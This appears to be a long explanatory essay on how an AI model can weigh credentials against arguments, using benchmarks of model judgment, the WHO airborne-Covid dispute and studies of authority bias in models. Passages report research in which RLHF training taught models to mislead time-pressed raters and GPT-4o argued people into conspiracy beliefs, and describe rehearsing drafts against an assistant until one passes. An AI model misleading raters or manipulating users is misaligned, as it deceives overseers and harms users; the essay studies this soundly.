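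Models did better with proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of model-written proofs with human verdicts. The best model judge it tested was right about 85% of the time, and human judges about 90%. Models were less reliable when the question itself contained the mistake. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time, very close to the 30% assumed for a plain reading. Newer models have replaced all of these, and Axiom's agents have since found errors in published proofs that specialists had missed, so current models probably make these mistakes much less often.

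Models are still poor at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the lowest was about 41%.

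To build the test, Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The 77% therefore applies only to experts judging unusually clear cases.

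Two biases explain some of the models' mistakes. Their stated probabilities changed by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question, though they tested this on only 18 pairs. Many users tell an assistant what they want to know right before asking whether an argument is good, so the assistant may judge how well the argument answers their question rather than how good it is.

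A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the human raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had written little and couldn't search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest. But three newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), with two scoring near chance and one below it.

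The test measures agreement with experts, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful research. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research judgment by the outcomes of experiments. Models and human experts design experiments, see the results and decide what to try next, with the same time, computing power and coding assistant. The best model beat the human score, which for each task is the best of at least two attempts by researchers with directly relevant experience. The two tests differ in many ways, but both results fit the ranking of checks. Models seem to judge ideas much better when they can try them out than when they can only read about them.

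### Fifty versions of a bad argument

A check's false-acceptance rate assumes that the author had one attempt. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad arguments, and someone writes 50 independent versions of one. The chance that at least one version passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923

So the author gets at least one version through 92% of the time. On average 2.5 versions pass, and the chance that at least one passes is above 50% after 14 attempts.

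The assistant sees only the version that passed. If the check passes 90% of arguments for true claims and 5% of arguments for false ones, a pass normally has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. But if the author of a false claim has had 50 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The ratio falls to 90/92, and the pass is no longer evidence that the claim is true. At the rates in the table, 50 attempts would get a false claim past a rerun 64% of the time and past a machine-checked proof 5% of the time.

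This can happen without anyone trying to deceive. If fifty people each post an honest argument that vaccines cause autism, readers will share the most convincing one, and a user who pastes it into a chat may not know the other 49 exist. The same effect could have occurred in Baig and colleagues' results. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would score about 60% roughly one time in 25, so if all 19 models they tested had guessed independently, the best would have reached that score about half the time. Fable 5's score rose with effort in two versions of the test, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

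Real attempts are seldom independent. If all 50 versions contain a flaw that the check always catches, they all fail. But an author who learns why each version failed can have a better than 92% chance of getting one through. AI has made extra versions very easy to produce, and someone who wants to mislead users of a popular assistant can test drafts on that assistant until one passes. Other users will consult a model with the same weaknesses, so that draft will probably pass for them too.

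The best protection is a second check that the author couldn't rehearse against. If it also passes 5% of bad arguments, but for unrelated reasons, it will stop 95% of those that got through the first, and the author's overall chance of getting a bad argument accepted falls from 92% to about 4.6%. Another company's model may make too many of the same mistakes, so rerunning the code or opening the cited sources is usually safer than asking a second reader.

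### False arguments written by AI

Several experiments show that AI can make false conclusions convincing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss with OpenAI's GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and instructed the model to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar effects. When told to use only accurate information, the model became much worse at promoting the theories, which suggests that many of its arguments depended on false statements that a search could have exposed.

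In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A large number of specific facts is therefore a reason to check a few of them, though readers, and models trained to imitate them, may take it as a sign of a good argument.

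Developers can produce this problem by accident. Many companies train models partly on human ratings of their answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that such training made models better at convincing raters who had only a few minutes, but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, they had learned, for example, to write wrong programs that were harder for people to debug.

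### Hiding the author and finding the best reply

An assistant should judge an argument before it learns who made it. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, showed how much an author's name can affect people who believe they are judging the work. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher early in his career. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

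The experiment doesn't show which reviewers were right about the paper. A reviewer could also reasonably expect a Nobel laureate's work to be better than average. But an editor who reads a favourable review and then adds something for Smith's reputation is counting the reputation twice. An assistant can avoid this by removing names, affiliations and journal titles, recording how good the argument seems, and only then using the credential to set the prior odds. AI judges respond to names and labels too, so a separate copy of the model that never sees them should rate the argument. This works less well when the source can be identified from the argument itself, for example because it repeatedly cites the author's earlier papers.

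The assistant should also look for the best reply to an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models that argued for different answers. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Without that check, the debates might have been as inconclusive as the exchanges Alexander read between Velikovsky and his critics.

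Often no one has written a good reply to an argument, even when the argument is wrong. Scott Alexander notes that biologists have answered creationists point by point, but that historians rarely bother with fringe history. An assistant shouldn't take the experts' silence to mean they have no answer. It can write the strongest reply itself, then look for a factual point the two sides disagree on and check it. If neither side's case depends on anything checkable, more argument is unlikely to help, and the assistant should stay close to its prior.

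The assistant can more easily notice what an author left out if it decides what to expect before it reads. For the blogger's claim, it might want the line of code, the document that explains the group labels, the output of a full rerun, and a search of the remaining code for anything that swaps the labels back. If the post has only the first three, it may seem complete to a reader who made no list, but an assistant that made one will notice that the search is missing and can do it in a few minutes.

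## Answering the user when the two conflict

Sometimes an institution has genuine credentials, a critic's argument passes every check the assistant can run, and the two still reach opposite conclusions. Before answering, the assistant should find out why. The institution may never have seen the argument, or may have seen it and answered it. It may be stating a policy rather than a finding, or its staff may know of evidence that the critic left out.

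### Four reasons for a conflict

Dates usually show whether an institution could have seen an argument. If a health agency last reviewed a page in 2023 and the critic relies on a trial from 2025, the agency's position is evidence about the older research and should count for little against the new trial. The agency's later silence counts against the critic only if someone there has read the criticism. Suppose the agency changes its page within a year in response to 60% of the sound criticisms it reads and 5% of the unsound ones. If it has certainly read this one and a year passes without a change, an assistant that was 50% confident the critic was right should lower its confidence to 30%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone there has read it, the assistant should lower its confidence only to 49%.

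Institutions usually answer critics in a letter to a journal, the minutes of a meeting, or a review that lists the studies it excluded and explains why. The assistant should judge the reply like any other argument. If the psychologists point to a later line of code that swaps the labels back, the blogger's argument fails. If they reply only that the blogger isn't a psychologist, they have seen the argument and haven't rebutted it, which should make the assistant slightly more confident in the blogger.

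Official statements are often advice about what to do rather than claims about the facts. A food agency might tell people to throw away leftover soup after two days because a simple rule is easy to follow, even though its own scientists think the soup is usually safe for four. A critic who shows that three-day-old soup is usually safe hasn't contradicted those scientists. Signs that a statement is advice include words like "recommend", reasons based on cost or supplies, and a different recommendation from another agency with the same evidence. The assistant should give such a statement less weight as evidence about the facts and look for the agency's review of the research.

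The assistant can find evidence that a critic left out by comparing the two sides' references. If the agency cites a large trial that the critic never mentions, the assistant should be less sure of the critic, at least until it has read the trial. Sometimes the assistant can't read the evidence because it is unpublished. The US drug regulator had files on 22 antidepressant trials that companies never published, so its opinion of those drugs deserved extra weight even when it gave no reasons. Few institutions deserve extra weight for this reason. A school board that buys the memory course, for example, almost certainly has no unpublished trials of it.

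### The claim that Covid-19 was not airborne

Several of these reasons applied at once in the dispute over how Covid-19 spreads. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a *Nature* timeline, records how the World Health Organization (WHO) changed its wording.

| Date | What WHO told the public |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | Spread by aerosols (small floating particles) in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
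| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread "can occur in specific settings", such as restaurants, choir practices and offices |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended in the air or travel more than a metre |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for this kind of spread |

The two sides also used "airborne" differently. WHO reserved it for spread by particles under 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) that stay infectious over long distances and times. *New WHO guidance calls for more evidence on airborne transmission* (Steenhuysen, Erman and colleagues, 2020) reports that two of WHO's critics, Jose Jimenez and Linsey Marr, counted any infection caught by inhaling the virus. Marr was more worried about people breathing in aerosols close up or in the same room than over long distances. An assistant therefore needs a claim that doesn't depend on the word, for example that people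 outside hospitals often caught the virus by breathing in small particles floating in indoor air.

An assistant trained after 2021 already knows how the virus spreads, so it will tend to overestimate how strong the early evidence was. It can reduce this bias by using only the documents available at each date, and by asking how convincing it would have found them if the virus had turned out to spread mainly by touch.

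### What an assistant could have concluded in March 2020

In its fact check *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO told the public that droplets from coughs and speech are too heavy to hang in the air. It was much less certain in a technical brief published the same week, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). There it accepted that airborne spread might be possible during procedures such as putting a breathing tube into a patient, and called for studies of whether the air in other patients' rooms contained the virus. It also noted that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for Covid-19 patients. An assistant that read the brief would have learned that "NOT airborne" went further than WHO's own evidence, and that major health agencies disagreed about precautions.

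WHO's main evidence was that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. That is strong evidence only if the investigators would have recognised airborne transmission when it happened. If someone catches a virus from a relative at dinner, the case record will look the same whether they inhaled aerosols or were infected by droplets. WHO also discounted a laboratory experiment in which the virus lasted up to three hours in aerosols, because a powerful machine had produced the aerosols. That is a fair objection to conclusions about how much virus a cough puts into the air, but a weaker one to conclusions about how long the virus survives there.

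On 1 April 2020, the US National Academies wrote to the White House science office that the available studies were consistent with people releasing SARS-CoV-2 into the air by normal breathing (*Rapid Expert Consultation on the Possibility of Bioaerosol Spread of SARS-CoV-2*, 2020). Researchers in Nebraska had found the virus's genetic material more than six feet from patients and in the hallways outside their rooms, but had not managed to find infectious virus. The Academies also warned against assuming that one respiratory virus behaves like another.

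Most specialists had thought since the 1930s that such viruses spread mainly through larger droplets and contaminated surfaces. Given that history and the new studies, putting the chance that aerosol spread was common at about 40% seems defensible, though a careful assistant might have said 25% or 55%. The assistant had no good grounds for telling users that the virus was airborne, or for repeating as fact that it wasn't.

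### The open letter of July 2020

Morawska and Milton (2020), in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, appealed to WHO and other health bodies with the support of 239 scientists. They calculated that in ordinary indoor air, a 5-micrometre droplet drifts tens of metres before it falls from head height to the floor. They also cited studies of other viruses and video from a Chinese restaurant, where diners at separate tables had caught the virus with no sign of direct or indirect contact. They admitted that the evidence was incomplete, but considered it no more so than the evidence for transmission by large droplets and surfaces.

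WHO had already seen the argument. Scientific American's *Mounting Evidence Suggests Coronavirus Is Airborne* reports that Lidia Morawska first contacted the agency months earlier and that WHO's panel of 35 experts had discussed airborne transmission at least four times. Cyprus Mail's *WHO acknowledges ‘evidence emerging’ of airborne spread of Covid-19* reports that Jimenez told reporters the scientists went public because WHO was "refusing to hear the evidence after many conversations".

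By then, outbreaks had provided better evidence. In March, 61 members of a choir near Seattle had rehearsed for two and a half hours, with hand sanitizer at the door and no hugs or handshakes. At least 33 caught the virus and two died. On a tour bus in China, one passenger infected eight others, including someone who sat 4.5 metres away and used a different door. In the restaurant, researchers had used a tracer gas to follow the air from an air-conditioning unit past the tables where the infected people sat.

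WHO answered the letter three days later in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). It pointed out that nobody had found infectious virus in air samples, and that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the outbreaks. Some health workers who wore medical masks and took precautions against droplets and contact had avoided infection, which suggested that aerosols had not spread the virus there. The letter mentioned neither those health workers nor the air samples in which researchers found no trace of the virus, so WHO did know of evidence that its critics had left out.

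The reports on health workers were real evidence against the critics, although hospital rooms usually have better ventilation than rehearsal rooms. The air samples were weaker evidence, because typical sampling devices damage the virus. Julian Tang, a virologist who contributed to the letter, told Scientific American that researchers would therefore often fail to grow the virus even if it had been infectious. WHO also applied a lower standard to surfaces. It acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated infection from a contaminated surface, yet considered this route likely. An assistant that knew nothing about aerosols could have noticed the difference in standards by comparing two sections of the brief.

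WHO's argument from close contact was weak too. Most people caught the virus from someone near them, but aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both the droplet and aerosol theories predict this. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (2021) treats the inference from close contact to droplets as a logical fallacy. It also describes an article in which WHO's advisers claimed considerable support for the droplet theory. They cited three sources, which an assistant could have traced in a few minutes: a report on one family, a single hospital case with negative air samples, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus.

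WHO's Benedetta Allegranzi asked why the aerosol theory came mainly from engineers and specialists in airborne particles and not from clinicians. The signatories included 40 physicians, virologists and infectious-disease epidemiologists, and how long a particle stays in the air is a question for an aerosol scientist. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) describes most of WHO's expert group as clinicians with a background in hospital infections who had engaged little with that kind of evidence. Both sides therefore had relevant credentials, so the case doesn't justify believing an anonymous blogger over WHO.

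An assistant could have started with a 40% chance that aerosol spread was common, which is odds of 2 to 3. If each of the three outbreaks was twice as probable with common aerosol spread as without it, the combined likelihood ratio is 8. But scientists and reporters had picked out these outbreaks because they were striking, so a ratio of 4 might be fairer, which gives odds of 8 to 3, or 73%. WHO's panel had seen the argument and still had doubts, and counting those doubts as a ratio of 0.7 lowers the estimate to 65%. The assistant shouldn't have counted the 239 signatures as separate pieces of evidence, since the signatories were endorsing the same studies.

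### The later revisions

In October 2020 WHO accepted that aerosol spread happened in places such as restaurants and offices. Because the agency had resisted this conclusion for months, its change of mind was stronger evidence than another supporter's signature. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the assistant's estimate rises from 65% to 88%. By April 2021, when WHO explained that aerosols could travel more than a metre, little remained in dispute except what share of infections they caused. An assistant that waited for WHO to use the word "airborne" would have waited until December 2021, when it appeared in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), and would have learned almost nothing new from it.

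WHO did little to draw attention to these changes. Zeynep Tufekci, in *The Few Sentences That Explain Much of What Went Wrong* (2021), says the agency quietly added a few words and sentences in the April revision. WHO also left the March 2020 tweet online, and told The BMJ that its policy was not to delete any communications. An assistant can therefore still retrieve the tweet and mistake it for WHO's current view. A newer statement isn't always better, as the CDC's rewritten page on autism showed, so the assistant needs to know what changed and why.

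Policy concerns may explain part of the delay. May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), thinks WHO tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves wrong. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suspected that the agency was worried about the cost of better ventilation and masks for poorer countries. These are outsiders' guesses about WHO's reasons. If they are right, WHO's reluctance was weaker evidence about the virus than it appeared, but an assistant in 2020 could not have known how much weaker.

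### Acting on a view that is probably false

An assistant at 40% in March 2020 thought that aerosol spread was probably not common. It could still have told people to open their windows. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if the dissenters are right, where p is the chance that they are. The precaution pays on average when:

p × 20 > 1

So it is worth taking whenever p is above 5%. If it would avert only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, still well below 40%.

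The threshold for recommending a precaution depends on the precaution as well as on the belief. In March 2020 Donald Milton, who later co-wrote the open letter, told NPR (2020) that a sick person at home should wear a mask and that the household should crack open a window if possible. Opening a window had almost no downside. The most protective masks were scarce, so using one at home might leave a nurse without one. If that risk raised the downside from 1 to 10, the threshold became 50%, and an assistant that was 40% confident in the belief should have recommended the window but not the mask.

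Institutions can make the same separation. Scientific American reported that in July 2020 the British government's scientific advisers considered the evidence for aerosol spread weak but still recommended measures against it. WHO advised good ventilation while calling for more research. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) found Britain's initial infection-control guidance flawed because its writers had assumed that the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread by aerosols. The inquiry now wants hospital guidance to cover every plausible route of transmission until the evidence rules it out, and to explain the reasoning behind each precaution, according to its page *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*.

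A low threshold could make an assistant too easily swayed by alarming claims, because anyone can describe a terrible loss and propose a small precaution against it. Suppose 100 critics each recommend a precaution that costs $1 and would avert a $20 loss, and only one of them is right. Following all 100 recommendations would cost $100 and save $20. Each claim has a 1% chance of being true, so none reaches the 5% threshold. The assistant also has to check the size of the claimed loss, because critics can exaggerate the damage as well as invent the danger.

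Giving up something that works is a different matter. Suppose a critic argues that a standard heart drug does nothing. A patient who stops taking it gains 1 if the critic is right, by avoiding the expense and side effects, but loses 20 if the critic is wrong. Stopping pays only when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20

That requires p to be above 20/21, or about 95%. The blogger's 92% after a successful rerun would be enough to advise a parent not to buy a memory course, but not enough to advise a patient to stop a heart drug. The assistant can tell the patient that the drug probably doesn't work, but advise them to keep taking it until they have spoken to their doctor.

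Users also have different amounts to lose. In 2020, a choir of healthy students and a choir of 80-year-olds could have accepted the same 65% estimate and reasonably made different decisions about rehearsing. An assistant that quietly raised its estimate to make the older choir more careful would mislead the students. If it gives the estimate separately from its advice, both choirs can use the estimate.

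### Wording the answer

A useful answer gives the institution's position, the argument against it, the assistant's own estimate, and what would change that estimate. Suppose a choir director had asked on 10 July 2020 whether it was safe to rehearse indoors again if everyone stayed two metres apart. A good answer might have read:

> Probably not. WHO said yesterday that the virus spreads mainly through larger droplets and close contact, and that spread through floating particles in crowded, badly ventilated rooms is possible but unproven. A group of 239 scientists thinks this airborne spread is important, and an outbreak at a choir rehearsal near Seattle supports their view. They have roughly a two in three chance of being right. Finding infectious virus in the air of ordinary rooms would raise that chance, and repeatedly failing to find it with equipment that doesn't damage the virus would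 lower it. Meeting outdoors would be much safer. Opening the windows helps but may not be enough for a long rehearsal.

The answer is cautious about windows because, in Morawska's model of the Seattle rehearsal, no amount of ventilation would have made two and a half hours acceptably safe. The answer also gives the date of WHO's position and takes it from the July brief rather than the tweet, because quoting only an institution's clumsiest sentence makes the critic's case look stronger than it is.

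If the assistant had instead written "Experts say Covid-19 isn't airborne," the director would not have learned which experts said it, when they said it, how sure they were, or that other experts disagreed. If the director later read about the open letter, the assistant would have looked ignorant or dishonest.

"Scientists disagree about whether Covid-19 is airborne" was true, but it would have been equally true if only three scientists out of a thousand had dissented. Giving the user only that sentence is false balance, which means presenting two positions as if the evidence for them were about equal when it isn't. If the assistant would write the same sentence whether it thought airborne spread was 5% or 95% likely, the user can't learn from it what the assistant thinks. The assistant should leave out its estimate only when it has no basis for one, and then it should say so.

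When reporting a disagreement, it helps to explain the reasons for it. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, an analysis of early Canadian news coverage, found that reporters and commentators did this after the open letter, discussing reasons such as the difference between laboratory experiments and what happens in the community. The assistant could tell the choir director in one sentence that WHO wanted someone to find infectious virus in the air, and that the critics thought this test was too hard to pass with existing equipment.

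The assistant's wording should also be about as precise as its estimate. If a figure depends on guessed likelihood ratios, "roughly two in three" is better than "65%", which sounds measured. "May" and "could" are usually too vague, because people use them for anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. For the many users who want a short answer, the assistant can give the conclusion, the advice and a clause such as "though WHO considers this unproven", and offer the rest if they ask.

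### Should an assistant with millions of users lean towards institutions?

An assistant's mistakes reach everyone who asks, and the more people it serves, the more someone can gain by fooling it into spreading a false claim. Some people conclude that an assistant with very many users should give institutions more weight than its own estimate would justify.

However, an assistant that always defers repeats the institutions' mistakes just as widely. In March 2020 it would have told everyone who asked that Covid-19 was not airborne, and some would have kept their windows shut. Suppose 10,000 users ask about each of 1,000 disputed questions. If the institutions are right about 80% of the questions, an assistant that always defers gives 2 million wrong answers. If an assistant that weighs all the evidence is right about 85%, it gives 1.5 million. With one user per question, the totals would be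 200 and 150. The number of users multiplies both policies' errors equally, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one.

A defender of leaning could reply that people would hear the institutions' errors anyway, through news and official websites, whereas an assistant's mistaken dissent adds a new error. That is true, but its correct dissent also tells people something they would not otherwise have heard. Which effect matters more again depends on how often the dissent is right.

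Scale matters when harm grows faster than the number of people who act. One person stockpiling a drug because of a bad tip barely affects the supply, but if a million people do it, patients who need the drug go without. The assistant should count this added harm as a reason to set a higher threshold for giving the advice. It should not also lower its estimate that the drug works, because that would count the same concern twice and conflict with Anthropic's published instruction that Claude be calibrated even where official bodies disagree.

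Uniform deference can also make an agency's errors harder to find. If journalists, doctors and the agency's own staff all consult the same assistant, and it repeats the agency's view as its own, they may mistake that for an independent second opinion. An assistant can prevent this by naming the agency as the source and saying whether it has checked the evidence itself.

Developers can have an assistant check more thoroughly when many people will ask the same question. Spending several hours of computing on one person's question about a vitamin would be wasteful, but if a million people will ask it, the developer can justify having the assistant rerun the analyses, trace the citations and search for replies before answering anyone. The developer can also correct the answer for everyone who asks later, though people who have already read the old one may never learn of the change, like those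 who saw WHO's tweet and missed its quiet revisions.

The best argument for leaning towards institutions would apply even to an assistant with one user. Until the developer has measured how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with a health agency, the assistant should keep its estimates close to the agency's position on questions it can't check.

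## Testing how an assistant weighs sources

To find out whether an assistant relies on credentials or arguments, a developer has to change the credential while keeping the argument fixed, and then change the argument while keeping the credential fixed. Measuring how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with a health agency isn't enough, because a correct answer can come from either. An assistant that rejects a blogger's faulty argument, for example, may have found the fault or may simply doubt bloggers.

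### Four versions of the same post

Suppose the developer writes four versions of the post about the memory course. The author is an anonymous blogger in two of them and a statistician in the other two. Each author makes a sound argument once and a flawed one once. The assistant reads one version per conversation, reruns the code, and states how probable it is that the study's result is reversed. The developer then calculates two ratios:

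credential effect = odds for the statistician / odds for the blogger, with the same argument

argument effect = odds for the sound argument / odds for the flawed one, with the same author

With the figures assumed earlier, the credential should multiply the odds by 16. Passing a rerun multiplies them by 45 and failing it divides them by about 10, so the argument effect should be about 441. The table compares the warranted probabilities with an imaginary assistant's answers.

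| | Sound argument, passes the rerun | Flawed argument, fails the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger, warranted | 92% | 2.5% |
| Statistician, warranted | 99.4% | 29% |
| Blogger, assistant's answer | 60% | 20% |
| Statistician, assistant's answer | 96% | 80% |

The assistant considers the statistician's flawed argument 80% likely to be right because it barely uses the rerun. Its argument effect is only 6. Its credential effect is exactly 16, which matches her record, so it isn't showing authority bias, meaning that it doesn't give her standing more weight than her record warrants. Training it to trust statisticians less would lower the 80%, but it would also lower the 96% it gives her sound argument, which is already too low.

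Comparing percentages directly can also mislead. In the warranted rows, the statistician's lead grows from about 8 percentage points to more than 26 when the argument is flawed. A developer who looked only at percentage points might conclude that a perfectly calibrated assistant becomes biased when arguments are poor.

Psychologists have run crossed tests on people for decades. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981), reports one in which University of Missouri students heard a proposal to make seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a class at a local high school. The arguments were either strong, with statistics, or weak, with opinions and anecdotes. Some students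 also heard that the exam might begin the next year, and others that it might begin in ten years.

Argument quality mattered most to the students who might have to take the exam, while the source mattered most to those who wouldn't. This suggests that people rely more on credentials when they have little reason to think hard. A developer should test an assistant both when it has time and tools to check an argument and when it has to answer at once. The experiment can't show whether either group gave the commission the right amount of weight, because nobody has a record of how often commissions and high school classes are right about exams.

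### Conflicting facts with no argument

Most tests of AI systems have varied the source of a claim without giving any argument for it. For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The tables in each pair described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. Both versions were plausible, and the models couldn't have learned the answer in training. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability that a model chose each version.

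Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked first overall. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while academic titles made little difference.

This isn't evidence of authority bias. If a town's civil registry and a stranger on social media disagree about someone's date of birth, and neither gives a reason, it is sensible to believe the registry. To test for bias, the researchers would have needed to give the stranger better evidence, such as a copy of the birth certificate, and see whether the models still chose the registry.

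The models' response to repetition is easier to criticise. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's table. The average shift was 30 percentage points, even though repetition adds no new evidence. When two different users each had a copy of the table, the shift was 34 points, but when the researchers printed the table once and credited it to both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded much more to how often the table appeared than to how many users it was credited to. An assistant with this weakness could trust forty websites that copied one press release over the agency that corrected it.

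### An expert who endorses an answer

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added a line saying that a person of one of four ranks thought a particular answer was correct. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. A person of each rank endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another.

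In general, the higher the endorser's rank, the more an endorsement of the right answer raised accuracy and an endorsement of a wrong one lowered it. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its score rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. It didn't improve when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model was also more confident, on average, in the answers it gave.

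Mammen and colleagues describe this as authority bias. Whether it is depends on how often physicians are right, and in the experiment they were right exactly half the time, which no real physician would be on such questions. At that rate the endorsements left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at about 56%. If physicians were right 90% of the time, the same model would score:

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 19% ≈ 85%

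That is far better than the 54% it scored alone. It would have scored 90% by always following the physician, so if anything it deferred too little. The endorsements would have reduced its accuracy only if physicians were right less than about 48% of the time.

The algebra results look more worrying because a model can check algebra, but the researchers didn't let the models work through the problems. They only read off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter. Without an endorsement, the models got between 18% and 36% of the algebra questions right, and guessing among five options would score 20%. Following a professor is sensible when you can't work out the answer yourself. The experiment doesn't show what the models would have done after solving the problem and finding that the professor was wrong.

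### The same text under a different name

Other researchers have given models something to read and changed only the name attached to it. Of these studies, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a crossed test with real articles. It used news coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Twelve models chose one of the three articles about each event, first without seeing the outlets' names, then with the correct names, and then with the names swapped.

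Outlet names had a large effect, especially on larger models. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. So the models were responding partly to the name, not just to the politics of the text. But nobody had scored the articles for accuracy. If the favoured outlets make fewer factual mistakes, some preference for them would be warranted, and the experiment can't show how much.

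The models' preferences also depended on the subject. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to research papers with the same content, the models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. An assistant should likewise give a credential more weight on questions in its field. The models were worse at recognising a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its handle on X. A model that judges sources by how their names look could also favour an impostor with a convincing name.

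Developers often use models as judges to compare other models' answers. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) studied two models but tested "expert" labels only on GPT-4o. When an expert had supposedly written the first of two answers to a factual question and the other author was unknown, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges by adding a sentence about who had written each of two answers, then swapping the sentences.

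That 18-point difference might be reasonable, because a judge that can't verify an answer about physics has some reason to prefer the expert's. Such a preference is harder to defend when the judge is comparing short stories, since everything that makes a story good is on the page. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3-235B chose the first story 74 points more often when the labels described its author as educated and the other author as uneducated than when they said the reverse. This is among the clearest signs in these studies that a model gave a label too much weight.

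AI reviewers seem to favour famous authors, much as human reviewers do. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from a leading journal more than 400,000 times, under invented authors' names and attributed to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less famous public universities nearby. Papers from the less famous universities got lower quality scores in every field. Effects on decisions were smaller. Showing any author's name and university lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, but most of the differences in rejection between universities were too small to be statistically reliable.

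A quality score is meant to describe the paper, so raising it for Harvard is a mistake even if Harvard's researchers are usually better. But Howell and colleagues used only strong papers, so they couldn't tell whether a bad paper would score well if it came from a famous university. They describe an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers of varying quality. The models reliably distinguished better papers from worse ones, but they also rated papers higher when the authors were prominent men or came from elite institutions. To decide whether the models gave too much weight to who wrote a paper and where, someone would need to know which papers' findings were correct.

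### Why asking the model isn't enough

In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, a developer who asked the judge models for their reasons would usually have missed these effects. The models' explanations almost never mentioned whether a human, an expert or an AI system had supposedly written an answer, even when swapping the labels changed the choice. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the expert label and referred instead to things like clarity and completeness.

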